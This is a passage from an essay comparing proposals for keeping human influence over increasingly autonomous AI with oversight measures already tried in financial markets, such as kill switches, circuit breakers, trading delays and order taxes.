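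Other industries may be better guides than finance on some points. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, takes a method from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a firm must set out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI accepts that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Trading firms have a milder version of this problem whenever they retrain a model.

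### Proposals that markets have already tried

Kulveit and colleagues end with proposals for keeping human influence. Several have rough counterparts in finance, although nobody introduced them there to prevent disempowerment.

| Proposal | Nearest counterpart in markets | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much AI decides | Labels on automated orders and counts of automated trades | Good figures for trades, but none for investment decisions |
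| Require human oversight and limit autonomy | Kill switches, order limits and staff who answer for programs | Limits stop many errors, but authorities often find a missing one only after a loss |
| Restrict AI's part in markets | IEX's 350-microsecond delay | It works, but most trading stays on faster venues |
| Tax AI revenue and subsidise human participation | Italy's 2013 tax on orders that traders change or cancel within half a second | The tax is aimed at speed and does not pay for human traders |
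| Require AI that people can understand | The EU rule that compliance staff understand algorithms in general terms | Some developers still cannot explain their firm's strategies |
| Give people AI delegates | Execution algorithms that trade for investors | They carry out instructions cheaply but give savers no more say |
| Align the whole system with human interests | Circuit breakers and batch auctions | Circuit breakers are common, but batch auctions have not replaced continuous trading |

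Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by avoiding it. The history of markets fits this fairly well. Circuit breakers, which sacrifice almost no value on ordinary days and apply to everyone on an exchange, have lasted. Slower trading has been less successful where it was optional. Taiwan's stock exchange, which for years had matched orders in batches a few seconds apart, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

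Defining what a rule covers is also difficult. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to remove conflicts of interest from the predictive technology they use with investors. Frazier reports that members of Congress thought the definition broad enough to include spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. The scope of a law limiting the autonomy of AI in every kind of business would be much harder to define.

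Finance offers no test of some of the other proposals. Trading programs have never owned assets, so nobody has had to forbid them from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend faster democratic decision-making, which has no counterpart in finance. Regulators there needed more than a decade to get a working record of US share orders.

Measurement is probably the easiest proposal to adopt outside finance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. No one collected such figures while trading became automated, so order counts now have to serve as a proxy for decision counts. From the day it switches its agent on, the furniture maker could record how much the agent spends, how much of that spending a person reviews, and how often the reviewer changes the agent's choice.
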